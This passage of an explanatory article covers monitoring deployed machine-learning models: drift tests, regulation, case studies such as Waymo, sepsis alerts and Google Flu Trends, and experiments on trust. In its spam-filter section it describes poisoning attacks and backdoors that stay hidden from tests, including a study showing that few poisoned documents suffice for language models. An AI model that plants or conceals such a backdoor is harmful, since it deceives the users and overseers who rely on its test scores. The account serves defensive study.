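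A measure based on the features best predicted losses of AUC, though, so the right signal depends on which kind of harm matters. Both networks were mediocre, with average AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the minimum of 0.75 the researchers had set in advance. Two better networks gave the same result when the features changed and the outputs did not. When the researchers also changed those networks' outputs directly, the feature monitor missed all six changes, while the output monitor detected the four larger ones, which also worsened the Brier score.

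Some harmful changes do not alter the distribution of a model's inputs or outputs. Suppose the same sorts of people apply for loans as before and a credit model gives them the same scores, but a recession doubles the share who default. This is concept drift with no change in the inputs. Every test described so far would miss it, however much unlabelled data was available, because the two distributions being compared would be identical. Detecting the change requires data on defaults.

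### Tracking errors as answers arrive

When correct answers arrive, a monitor can track the error rate directly. The Drift Detection Method, which Gama and colleagues published in 2004, keeps a running error rate p and its standard deviation s. It stores the values of p and s from the point where p + s was lowest, and raises an alarm when the current p + s reaches the stored p plus three times the stored s. If p was 10% at that point, after 900 cases, s was one percentage point, so the alarm comes when p + s reaches 13%.

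Checking after every case creates many chances for a false alarm. In a simulation in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) recalculated an ordinary confidence bound as data arrived. The bound should have failed 10% of the time, but the share of runs in which it had failed at least once soon exceeded 10%. Dividing the 10% among the checks makes real changes harder to detect, because each check must be stricter. One standard scheme allows the hundredth check only a 0.0006% chance of failure.

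Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use bounds that hold at every moment at once. Their test works as follows:

1. The developer chooses a tolerance ε, the largest acceptable rise in the error rate.
2. From labelled test data, the program calculates an upper bound U on the original error.
3. As new answers arrive, it keeps updating a lower bound L on the average error since launch.
4. It raises an alarm when L exceeds U + ε.

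If each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of ever failing, a model whose average error stays within the tolerance has at most a 5% chance of triggering an alarm, however long the monitor runs. This holds for any kind of distribution shift, as long as the cases are independent.

The test therefore ignores harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean handwritten digits, then tested it on blurred digits, digits with zigzag lines across them, and digits shifted within the frame. With a tolerance of ten percentage points, only the shifted digits consistently triggered an alarm, although people would probably find them the easiest to read. In another experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the heaviest consistently did enough harm to trigger an alarm.

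The protection against false alarms can also cause the method to miss real increases in error. Suppose a model's error is 5% on 1,000 test examples, the upper bound is 7.5%, and the tolerance is five points. The alarm then sounds only when L passes 12.5%. If the true error settles at 11%, it has risen by more than the tolerance but will probably never trigger an alarm. A larger test set would narrow the gap between the measured error and the upper bound.

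Averaging over the whole period since launch also slows detection. If a model's error rate is 5% for 1,000 cases and then rises to 20%, its running average takes another 500 cases to reach 10%. One remedy is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any test does. But if each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the average wait before a false alarm is only guaranteed to be at least 20 steps, so each test needs a much lower chance of a false alarm. For a related method, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay is shorter when the error rises more.

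### Stretching a few labels

Most monitors receive some correct answers but not many. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a small labelled sample with many unlabelled cases. A second model guesses the missing answers, and the labelled sample corrects for its mistakes. In its simplest form,

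estimated error = G_u + (T_l − G_l)

where G_u is the monitored model's error on the unlabelled cases, judged by the guesses. T_l is its true error on the labelled cases, and G_l is its error on those same cases, judged by the guesses.

Suppose the second model's guesses give an error rate of 6% on 2,000 unlabelled cases. On 100 labelled cases, its guesses give 7%, but the true rate is 12%. The corrected estimate is 6 + (12 − 7) = 11%. This estimate is right on average however bad the second model is, because the correction removes any consistent bias in the guesses. Bad guesses only make the estimate noisier, and the method can give them less weight.

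Zhang and colleagues feed this estimate into a test like that of Podkopaev and Ramdas and prove that the limit on false alarms still holds. They report earlier detection than with labels alone in experiments on images, language models and telecommunications. The proof assumes that the labelled cases are a random sample of current cases. A bank learns about repayment only from the applicants it accepted, so its labels would not meet this condition.

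### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A developer with no new labels can try to estimate accuracy from the model's confidence. The simplest estimate is the average confidence, but models are often overconfident on unfamiliar data, as in the cows and camels example.

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) propose average thresholded confidence (ATC), which estimates a model's error rate on unlabelled data. Suppose a model gets 40 of 1,000 validation images wrong. The developer finds a threshold, say 0.62, such that the model's confidence is below it on exactly 40 of the images, though not necessarily the 40 it got wrong. If the model's confidence is below 0.62 on 110 of 1,000 new, unlabelled images, the estimated error rate is 11%.

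Garg and colleagues compared ATC with other methods on many data sets. One of these other methods trains two copies of a model and estimates the error from how often they disagree. The table shows the average difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, for the version of ATC that measures confidence by entropy.

| New data | Average confidence | Disagreement between two copies | ATC |
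|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, natural shift | 6.9 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Satellite images from WILDS | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Animals, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Animals, new subgroups | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subgroups | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC was the most accurate of the three in every row. In the last two rows, the new images belonged to the same broad classes as the training images but to subgroups absent from training, as if a model trained to recognize dogs from some breeds were tested on others. Errors of 11 to 18 points in these rows make the estimate almost useless for deciding whether to keep using a model.

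Garg and colleagues also prove that, without an assumption about the shift, no method of this kind can work in every case, just as no method of adapting a model can.

Unlabelled data alone cannot always show whether a shift has made a model more or less accurate. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have an infection, and 90% of infected patients and 20% of the others cough. A model that diagnoses infection whenever a patient coughs is wrong for 15% of patients. Later, the share of patients who cough rises from 55% to 76%. Either covariate shift or label shift could produce this change. Under covariate shift, patients with and without a cough are each as likely to be infected as before, and the model's error rises to 16.5%. Under label shift, infected and uninfected patients are each as likely to cough as before, but 80% of patients are now infected, and the model's error falls to 12%.

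### Monitoring in practice

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, describe the difficulties that practitioners report. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the work in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. Its staff held three workshops in 2025, with experts from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 from universities and companies, and reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' comments by theme. The result is six categories of monitoring:

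| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended |
| Operational | Whether it provides consistent service |
| Human factors | How people interact with it, and whether it is transparent and of high quality |
| Security | Whether attackers can exploit or misuse it |
| Compliance | Whether it follows laws, standards and guidelines |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether its wider effects are good for people |

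Drift falls under functionality. Participants had trouble telling when a model had become out of date, and many lacked correct answers to check it against. They also asked how to set a baseline and how large a deviation should trigger a review. The sequential tests described above require both choices but do not determine either one. Some participants were also unsure what to do once a monitor had found an anomaly. *New Report*, a summary on NIST's website, lists how often to monitor among the open questions.

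Rao and colleagues collected opinions and did not test monitoring methods. Their work shows which problems practitioners raise, but not how common those problems are or which methods solve them. They also focused on generative AI, such as chatbots, where a question may have many acceptable answers and a reference answer is especially hard to define.

### Legal duties after release

The European Union's AI Act requires monitoring of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, lending and medicine. Article 15 requires these systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Article 72 requires providers to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing performance data after release. Neither article prescribes a drift test or sets a limit on how far accuracy may fall.

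These duties do not yet apply. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law moved the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires medical device manufacturers to report certain malfunctions, as well as deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to. A gradual loss of accuracy may never produce an event that anyone traces to the model. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance recommending that makers of AI-enabled devices plan how to monitor performance after release, but such guidance is not binding. That September, the agency asked the public how best to measure these devices' performance in real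 use, including how to detect drift.

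## Case reports of attack, unmodelled events, bias and drift

A monitor can show that a model's inputs or errors have changed, but not why. Woods's four possible causes are attacks, events the model leaves out, bias and drift. The cause is often hard to establish in real cases because different causes can produce the same figures. Some deviations have a fifth cause, a fault in the software or procedures around an unchanged model.

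### Attacks on a spam filter

Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users marking messages as spam or not spam. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, describes in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) how spammers exploited this. Some of the most advanced groups reported huge numbers of spam messages as not spam so that the filter would learn to let similar ones through. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein calls this model skewing, a form of data poisoning.

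Suppose 1,000 users each submit one report to a spam filter about a message with a certain link, and 990 of them mark the message as spam. Spammers then use 90 accounts to submit 9,000 reports that mark such messages as not spam. The share of spam labels falls from 99% to 9.9%, and a filter retrained on all 10,000 reports would probably let the link through. If only one report per account counted, the spammers would add just 90 labels, and the share would fall only to 91%.

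Bursztein recommends limits of this kind and two checks before a retrained filter goes live. Developers can run the old and new filters on the same traffic and compare their decisions, so any difference comes from the filters. They can also require the new filter to classify a fixed, hand-picked set of attacks and normal messages correctly.

A burst of "not spam" reports does not prove an attack, because users would also send many if the filter started blocking a popular newsletter. Google can tell the two apart by looking at which accounts sent the reports and what the messages contain. Bursztein doesn't say how Google ruled out innocent causes in the four cases, or whether any of the attempts succeeded.

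A successful attempt to skew the filter would have lowered its accuracy by letting through a lot of ordinary spam. A backdoor is harder to notice because it is a behaviour that a model learns from poisoned training data and shows only when the input contains a particular trigger. If none of a test's 10,000 questions contains the trigger, the backdoor does not affect the score. If one in 100,000 real requests contains it, and the model fails on all of these, average accuracy falls by at most 0.001 percentage points.

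Backdoors may also take less poisoned data than researchers had assumed. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that it took about the same number of poisoned documents to backdoor language models of very different sizes, although the largest data set was about 43 times the size of the smallest. Because the poisoned share shrinks as data sets grow, a check that looks for a large share of bad documents becomes less useful. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models, and the result may not extend to those.

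### Sepsis alerts when COVID-19 arrived

Epic built its original sepsis model years before COVID-19 appeared. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts as the pandemic reached four health systems, aligning the hospitals by the date of the first COVID-19 case.

| | Three weeks before the first case | Three weeks after | Change |
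|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | −35% |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | +43% |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | +12 points |

Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

The hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so they had fewer patients at low risk of sepsis. This alone would raise the share of patients with an alert. But even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered one, the original 953 alerts would have come from only 14% of the remaining patients. The actual share was 21%, so the cancellations cannot explain the whole rise, or why there were 410 more alerts a day.

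Some of the extra alerts may have been COVID-19 mistaken for sepsis, but others were probably correct, because the virus can cause sepsis. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, studied five Massachusetts hospitals from March 2020 to November 2022 and found sepsis associated with the virus in 28.2% of hospitalizations with a positive test.

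Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their counts don't show how many of the extra alerts were false. Finding out would require checking which flagged patients had sepsis, separately for those with and without the virus. Even correct alerts might have been of limited use, because many hospitals had designed their sepsis response around bacterial infections.

### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

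In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly passed school buses in Austin, Texas, that had stopped with red lights flashing and stop arms extended. This looks like an unmodelled event, meaning a situation the developers left out, though Waymo explains it differently.

The company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, describes a feature that stops its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on.

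Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on September 22. In October, its engineers investigated a rise in such cases and found the cause. The company updated the affected vehicles between November 5 and 17, and in December it formally recalled 3,067 of them. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

On this account, Waymo's developers had planned for school buses, but the failure occurred because a change to one part of the software affected another. The release date helps support this explanation.

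The August release does not seem to explain every incident, though. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that schools in Atlanta had recorded nine violations since May 2025, which suggests that at least one came before the release. Austin had recorded 23 by January 2026, some of them after the update. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times) reports that NHTSA later opened an investigation into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of came afterwards. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

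One of the later incidents had a different immediate cause, a remote assistant's wrong answer. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes it in the preliminary findings of *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin. It then queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", although the lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The car then passed the bus, as did five other vehicles.

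Waymo also met the Austin school district to discuss collecting data on different light patterns (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). This suggests the company was considering whether its cars had trouble recognising some buses' signals. Investigators cannot tell from a video of a car passing a bus whether the cause was a faulty prediction, a wrong answer from a human assistant or an unrecognised light. They could separate these causes by replaying the car's recorded sensor data through different versions of the software, and then again with the assistant's answer corrected.

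Other Waymo failures come closer to unmodelled events. Lung and Carlson report that during a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, its cars stopped and blocked traffic because the traffic lights were out. In May 2026 Waymo filed a recall (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026) because its cars sometimes slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on fast roads. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes two more recalls. One followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions but then lost sight of the officer. Waymo's developers certainly knew that roads flood and that officers direct traffic, but they had not handled a particular version of the event, so whether an event counts as unmodelled is a matter of degree.

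### Error rates in face recognition

Bias can be present from the day a model is launched, so it may appear as a difference in performance between groups without any drop over time. Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* made such differences widely known in 2018. It tested three commercial programs that classified people in photographs as male or female. Their error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

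Those programs are long out of date, but software still in use has shown similar gaps. British police compare pictures of suspects with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the search software for the Home Office, the UK interior ministry, which published the results in December 2025. The version in use dated from 2020, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

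The facial recognition software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and returns the photographs that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more correct matches but also more false ones. The false positive rate is the share of searches that return someone even though the person sought isn't in the database. The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025) reports test results in which this rate, at a lower threshold, was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people. An article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, reports that the number of false positives was particularly high for black women.

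An average can hide these differences, and it also changes with the mix of groups, as with the day and night images. If the shares of searches for Asian and black people rose from 5% each to 20% each, the average false positive rate would rise from 0.5% to 1.9%.

Separate error rates reveal a gap but not its cause. The developers may have trained the software on too few faces from some groups, or the photographs of some groups may have been less clear. The UK tests offer a clue, because a different program, from the company Idemia, had no significant differences between groups. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that it made no false matches for any group over a range of thresholds. If both tests used similar photographs, poor photographs alone can't explain the gap in the older program. (A score of zero also depends on the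 size of the test. No false matches in 300 searches is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%.)

UK police forces successfully lobbied to use a biased facial recognition system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports that the Home Office has since bought a new algorithm that it says has no statistically significant bias, with a trial planned for early 2026.

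### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate from people's searches how many Americans were seeing doctors with flu-like illness. The estimates could be checked against official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which came out later. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reported that the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. In the winter of 2012–13, Google's estimates reached more than twice the official figure.

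Errors that nearly always go in the same direction are systematic. Lazer and colleagues suggested two changes that could have increased searches about flu without any increase in illness. Alarming news about flu may have led healthy people to search for it, and Google had changed its search engine to suggest related searches and to show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms.

Suppose that 1,000 people with flu make 5,000 searches and healthy people make another 1,000. The model learns to estimate 1,000 cases from 6,000 searches. If news coverage raises the number of searches by healthy people to 4,000, the total is 9,000 and the model estimates 1,500 cases. If the search engine's suggestions instead prompt one extra search for every two that people would have made anyway, the total is also 9,000. Researchers cannot tell from the total whether the searchers or the search engine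 changed. They could tell from a record of which searches began with a suggestion, but those outside the search company did not have one.

The model may also have been poor from the start. Google chose 45 search terms from 50 million candidates because they matched past flu figures, and some of these may have matched only because people search for them in winter. That would be overfitting rather than drift. The model failed to track the 2009 swine flu pandemic, before the search engine changed, which supports this explanation. Lazer and colleagues found that forecasts based on the CDC's own figures from a few weeks earlier were more accurate than Flu Trends. Overfitting and drift probably both contributed, but the public evidence does not show how much each did.

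### Faults outside the model

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that answers had become worse. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces the problem to three bugs in the systems that run the models.

| Fault | Start | What went wrong | What users saw |
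|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | August 5 | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | Worse answers to some requests |
| Server settings | August 25 | The system sometimes gave a high probability to words that should have been very unlikely | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code |
| Compiler, the program that translates code for the chips | August 25 or 26 | A fast way of finding the likeliest next words sometimes left out the likeliest one | The same request could work once and fail the next time |

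The routing fault affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the fault more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests. A user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some users had a much worse experience than average. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

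Anthropic's ordinary tests did not detect the problem, partly because the models often recover from isolated mistakes and partly because the test results were noisy. For example, if a model normally succeeds on 90% of tasks but on only 50% of misrouted ones, misrouting 0.8% of requests lowers its average success by 0.3 percentage points. The score on a test of 1,000 tasks has a standard deviation of about one point from chance alone. Misrouting 16% of requests lowers the average by 6.4 points, which the test would detect, but only if its requests were routed in the same way as those of real users. Anthropic has since said that it will run tests continuously on the systems its customers use.

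Users could also have complained because they had started asking harder questions, or because Anthropic had reduced quality to save computing power, which it denies ever doing. The strongest evidence for the company's account is a short piece of code, written by its engineers, that reproduced the compiler fault on the specialised chips but gave correct results on an ordinary processor. Because the same code ran on both, neither the users nor the model could have caused the fault.

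That fault was hard to find partly because an earlier workaround had hidden it. Anthropic had added the workaround in December 2024 for a related problem. Its engineers removed it in August 2025, believing they had fixed the underlying cause, and this exposed the deeper fault. The date a problem appears can therefore point to the change that revealed it rather than the one that created it. The evidence for the other two bugs is Anthropic's own description, which outsiders cannot check without the company's records.

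### Dividing a drop among several causes

When several parts of the data distribution change at once, no single change accounts for the whole drop in performance. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) proposes dividing the drop among the parts that may have changed, using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result among the players who produced it.

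The vision model described earlier errs on 2% of day images and 20% of night images, and 90% of its images are taken during the day. Suppose night images rise to half of the total and a dirty lens raises the night error rate to 30%. The table shows the error rate with each combination of these changes.

| What has changed | Error | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8% | 0 |
| Only the mix of day and night | 11.0% | 7.2 |
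| Only the lens | 4.8% | 1.0 |
| Both | 16.0% | 12.2 |

The rises from each change alone add up to 8.2 points, but the actual rise is 12.2. The other four points arise because a lens that is dirty at night does more harm when there are more night images. The Shapley value divides the rise between the two changes by averaging each one's effect over the orders in which they could happen. The new mix adds 7.2 points if it comes first and 11.2 if it comes after the dirty lens, so its share of the 12.2 points is 9.2. The lens adds 1.0 point if it comes first and 5.0 if it comes second, so its share is 3.0.

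For n parts of the distribution, the share of part d is

Attr(d) = (1/n) Σ [Val(C ∪ {d}) − Val(C)] / K(C)

The sum runs over every set C of parts that doesn't include d. Val(C) is the change in error when only the parts in C have changed, and K(C) is the number of such sets with the same size as C. Ten parts give 1,024 combinations to evaluate, so Zhang and colleagues use approximations for large problems.

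Repairing a fault can reduce the error by a different amount than the fault's share. In the example, cleaning the lens would lower the error from 16% to 11%, or by five points rather than three, because half of the images are now taken at night.

In practice, developers have data from before and after all the changes, but not from cases where only some of the changes have happened. Zhang and colleagues estimate the error in those cases by importance-weighting the old examples. If the old data contained no pictures taken through a dirty lens, the method could not estimate the lens's effect, because it would have no such pictures to reweight.

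Developers must also know which variables cause which and have measured all of them. Zhang and colleagues describe a model that predicts y from x and loses the same amount of accuracy in two situations. In the first, x causes y and the distribution of x has changed. In the second, y causes x and the distribution of y has changed. The loss should be attributed to a different change in each situation, and developers generally cannot tell from data alone which situation they are in.

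Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained the model on patients from hospitals in the US Midwest, after removing some of the older patients to create a known cause of error, and applied it to 250 patients from the South. The model's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.0366 worse in the South, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age. When they added older patients to the training data, the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. This is good evidence that the method can detect a large change in age, but it doesn't confirm how the method divided the other 70% of the gap, because the true causes of that part were unknown.

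The method also assumes that the same model ran before and after the change, so it can't attribute anything to a fault like Anthropic's. Developers can test for such a fault first by running a stored copy of the original system on recent inputs. If the stored copy errs on 4% of them and the live system on 9%, differences between the two systems account for five points. Shapley values can then help explain any difference between the stored copy's 4% and its original error. They would identify which part of the data had changed, but not the cause. A change in the ages of patients, for instance, could come from an epidemic, a new clinic nearby or an error in the records.

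### Checks for each cause

The table lists the checks that best distinguish the five causes. These checks work only if the developer has kept the old model, the old data and a record of changes to the system.

| Cause | Usual trace | Check that separates it from the others | Form that average performance does not reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Many similar examples or reports from a few sources, all to one party's advantage | Trace the suspect data to its sources, then retrain without it and compare the two models on the same inputs | A backdoor whose trigger is absent from the test |
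| Unmodelled event | A sudden change that coincides with an event outside the system | Compare errors on cases with and without the event, using confirmed answers | An event too rare to affect the average, or one whose errors other changes offset |
| Bias | A gap between groups, often present since launch | Measure each group's errors at the same threshold, on inputs of similar quality | High error in a small group |
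| Drift | Errors that grow over time or keep going in one direction | Run the unchanged model on old and recent labelled data, and see whether retraining on recent data helps | Losses on some cases that gains on others cancel out |
| Fault around the model | A change that follows a software release, or different answers to the same input | Replay the same inputs through a stored copy and through each live server | A fault that affects few requests, or only servers that the tests don't use |

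No single check is conclusive. Retraining on recent data may also restore a model's performance after an unmodelled event begins, if the event is ongoing. A gap between groups can appear after launch because the population has drifted. The causes can also occur together, as they probably did in Google Flu Trends.

### Failures that nobody noticed

Every case here became public because someone noticed a problem and had a reason to report it. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, so the district could count violations. The federal investigation began with a media report of a single incident (NHTSA, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). When NHTSA opened the investigation, it noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

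Some people may also know about a failure long before the public does. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, learned of the bias in the police software only in late 2025. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner said it was disappointing that nobody had told the office earlier, even though it was in regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

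Case reports overrepresent failures with visible signs. Suppose 1,000 faults produce obvious errors and people report half of them, while another 1,000 cause harm without obvious errors and people report 2%. The public record would then contain 500 obvious faults and 20 hidden ones, and a reader would conclude from it that 96% of faults produce obvious errors, when the true share is 50%.

The organisations involved also decide much of what outsiders learn. Google, Waymo and Anthropic each explained their own failures or attacks, using records that only they held in full. Their explanations may well be right, and nobody else was better placed to find the causes. But a company has less reason to publish a case whose cause it never found, so the published cases probably make diagnosis look easier than it is.

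## Experiments on how unexpected errors affect trust

People who use a model rarely have the records its developer would need to diagnose a failure. They decide whether to keep relying on the model based on the right and wrong answers they see. Researchers can test Woods's claim that unpredictable behaviour erodes this trust by controlling which errors people see.

### Measuring trust and reliance

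Trust is a person's belief that a system will perform well enough to depend on. Researchers usually measure it by asking for a rating, such as confidence in a model on a scale from 1 to 5. Reliance is what people do, for example whether they let a model's forecasts decide their pay. In many experiments, people make an estimate, receive advice and may then revise the estimate. Their reliance is the

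weight on advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone guesses that a man weighs 143 pounds, is advised that he weighs 163, and changes the guess to 153, they have given the advice a weight of 50%. For yes-or-no questions, researchers can use the switch fraction, the share of disagreements in which the person switches to the model's answer.

Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's actual reliability. How often people follow a model is not enough to show whether their trust is calibrated. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases and a person follows it in 80. The person's reliance is perfect if those are the 80 cases the model got right, but if the person picks the cases at random, about 16 of the answers followed will be wrong. In many experiments, researchers therefore pay participants for correct decisions and measure what they earn.

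### Choosing a worse forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 people. In the first, participants predicted how well real business students had done compared with their classmates. One group first saw a statistical model's forecasts for 15 students along with the true results, a second made their own forecasts and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students. Other experiments had participants rank US states by number of airline passengers, or choose between the model's forecasts and another participant's.

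The model was more accurate than people in every experiment. People's forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's for students and 90–97% more for airline passengers. Of the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. Yet people who had seen the model's results chose it less often than people who had not. Even among those who had seen the model do better, this difference was statistically significant in three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison.

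The table gives average confidence on the scale from 1 to 5.

| Task and human forecaster | Model, results unseen | Model, both results seen | Human, results unseen | Human, both results seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, oneself | 3.04 | 2.63 | 2.70 | 2.66 |
| Airline passengers, oneself | 3.40 | 3.29 | 2.85 | 3.03 |
| Airline passengers, larger repeat | 3.75 | 3.36 | 2.92 | 2.90 |
| Students, another participant | 3.30 | 2.87 | 3.11 | 2.97 |

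People's confidence in the human forecaster changed little, although the human made larger mistakes than the model. After seeing the model perform, people were about equally confident in the model and the human, but most still bet on the human. Measuring trust only by ratings can therefore miss part of the change in how much people rely on a model.

Some of this loss of trust was warranted. In the larger airline experiment, people who had seen no results expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right. It ranked only about six exactly right, so people who lowered their expectations after seeing its results were correcting an error. But they overcorrected. The model's average error was about 4.4 ranks, which people who had seen no results estimated at 5.1 and those who had seen both forecasters' results estimated at 6.5. In the first experiment, using the model's forecasts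 would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for using their own.

The effect was moderate. In the larger airline experiment, among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 63% of those who had not seen its results chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

### Trust before any errors

People often prefer an algorithm's advice when they have not seen it fail. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave people identical advice but told some it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. When guessing from a photograph how heavy a man was, participants gave the advice a weight of 45% if they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% if they thought it came from people. The figures were 37% and 21% for predicting song rankings, and 38% and 26% for predicting romantic attraction.

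Logg and colleagues then repeated the choice from the airline experiment without a practice round. In their version, 88% of people chose the model over another participant, and 66% chose it over themselves.

These results are compatible with algorithm aversion, because Logg's participants received no feedback on accuracy. Dietvorst's participants who had seen no results also preferred the model or were indifferent. People seem to begin with fairly high trust in algorithms and lose some of it when they see mistakes. Whether they choose the algorithm also depends on the alternative, since people favour their own judgment over a stranger's.

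Even the people who preferred algorithmic advice used too little of it. In a further test, Logg and colleagues told people that an algorithm had based its estimate on the guesses of 314 others. People should have given such an average nearly full weight, but they gave it 34%.

Knowing a system's overall record may affect people differently from watching it make mistakes. *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) reanalysed data that other researchers had presented as evidence that people generally prefer human medical care. People preferred the human only when both providers had equally good records, and preferred the AI when they knew it had the better record.

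In exploratory analyses, *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that trust generally grew as people received repeated feedback showing that a system was accurate. Trust fell after people trusted the AI and it did worse than they would have done alone. Their next forecast also tended to be less accurate. Giving people some control may reduce this loss of trust. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by Dietvorst and colleagues, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts slightly.

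A more recent experiment suggests that a preference for algorithmic advice does not extend to every kind of joint work. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), all-human teams did better than teams with a supposed AI member, although a human expert secretly controlled the "AI". The difference was not significant on easy tasks. The reported statistics imply that there were only 22 teams, and the researchers did not vary how often the supposed AI made mistakes. The experiment therefore shows that beliefs about a teammate can matter before any errors occur, but it does not show how people respond to errors.

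### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

Under distribution shift, users may see a different accuracy in practice from the one stated in the model's documentation. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) reproduced this situation in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*. Participants predicted whether speed daters would want to see their dates again, then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. After 20 cases, they learned how accurate they and the model had been, then did 20 more.

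In the first experiment, the researchers told 1,994 people that the model's accuracy on earlier data was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, or gave them no figure. All groups saw the same predictions, and 80% of the first 20 were right. A higher stated accuracy made people switch to the model's answer more often. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in switching before the feedback and about 1% afterwards, so people came to rely mostly on their own experience instead of the stated figure.

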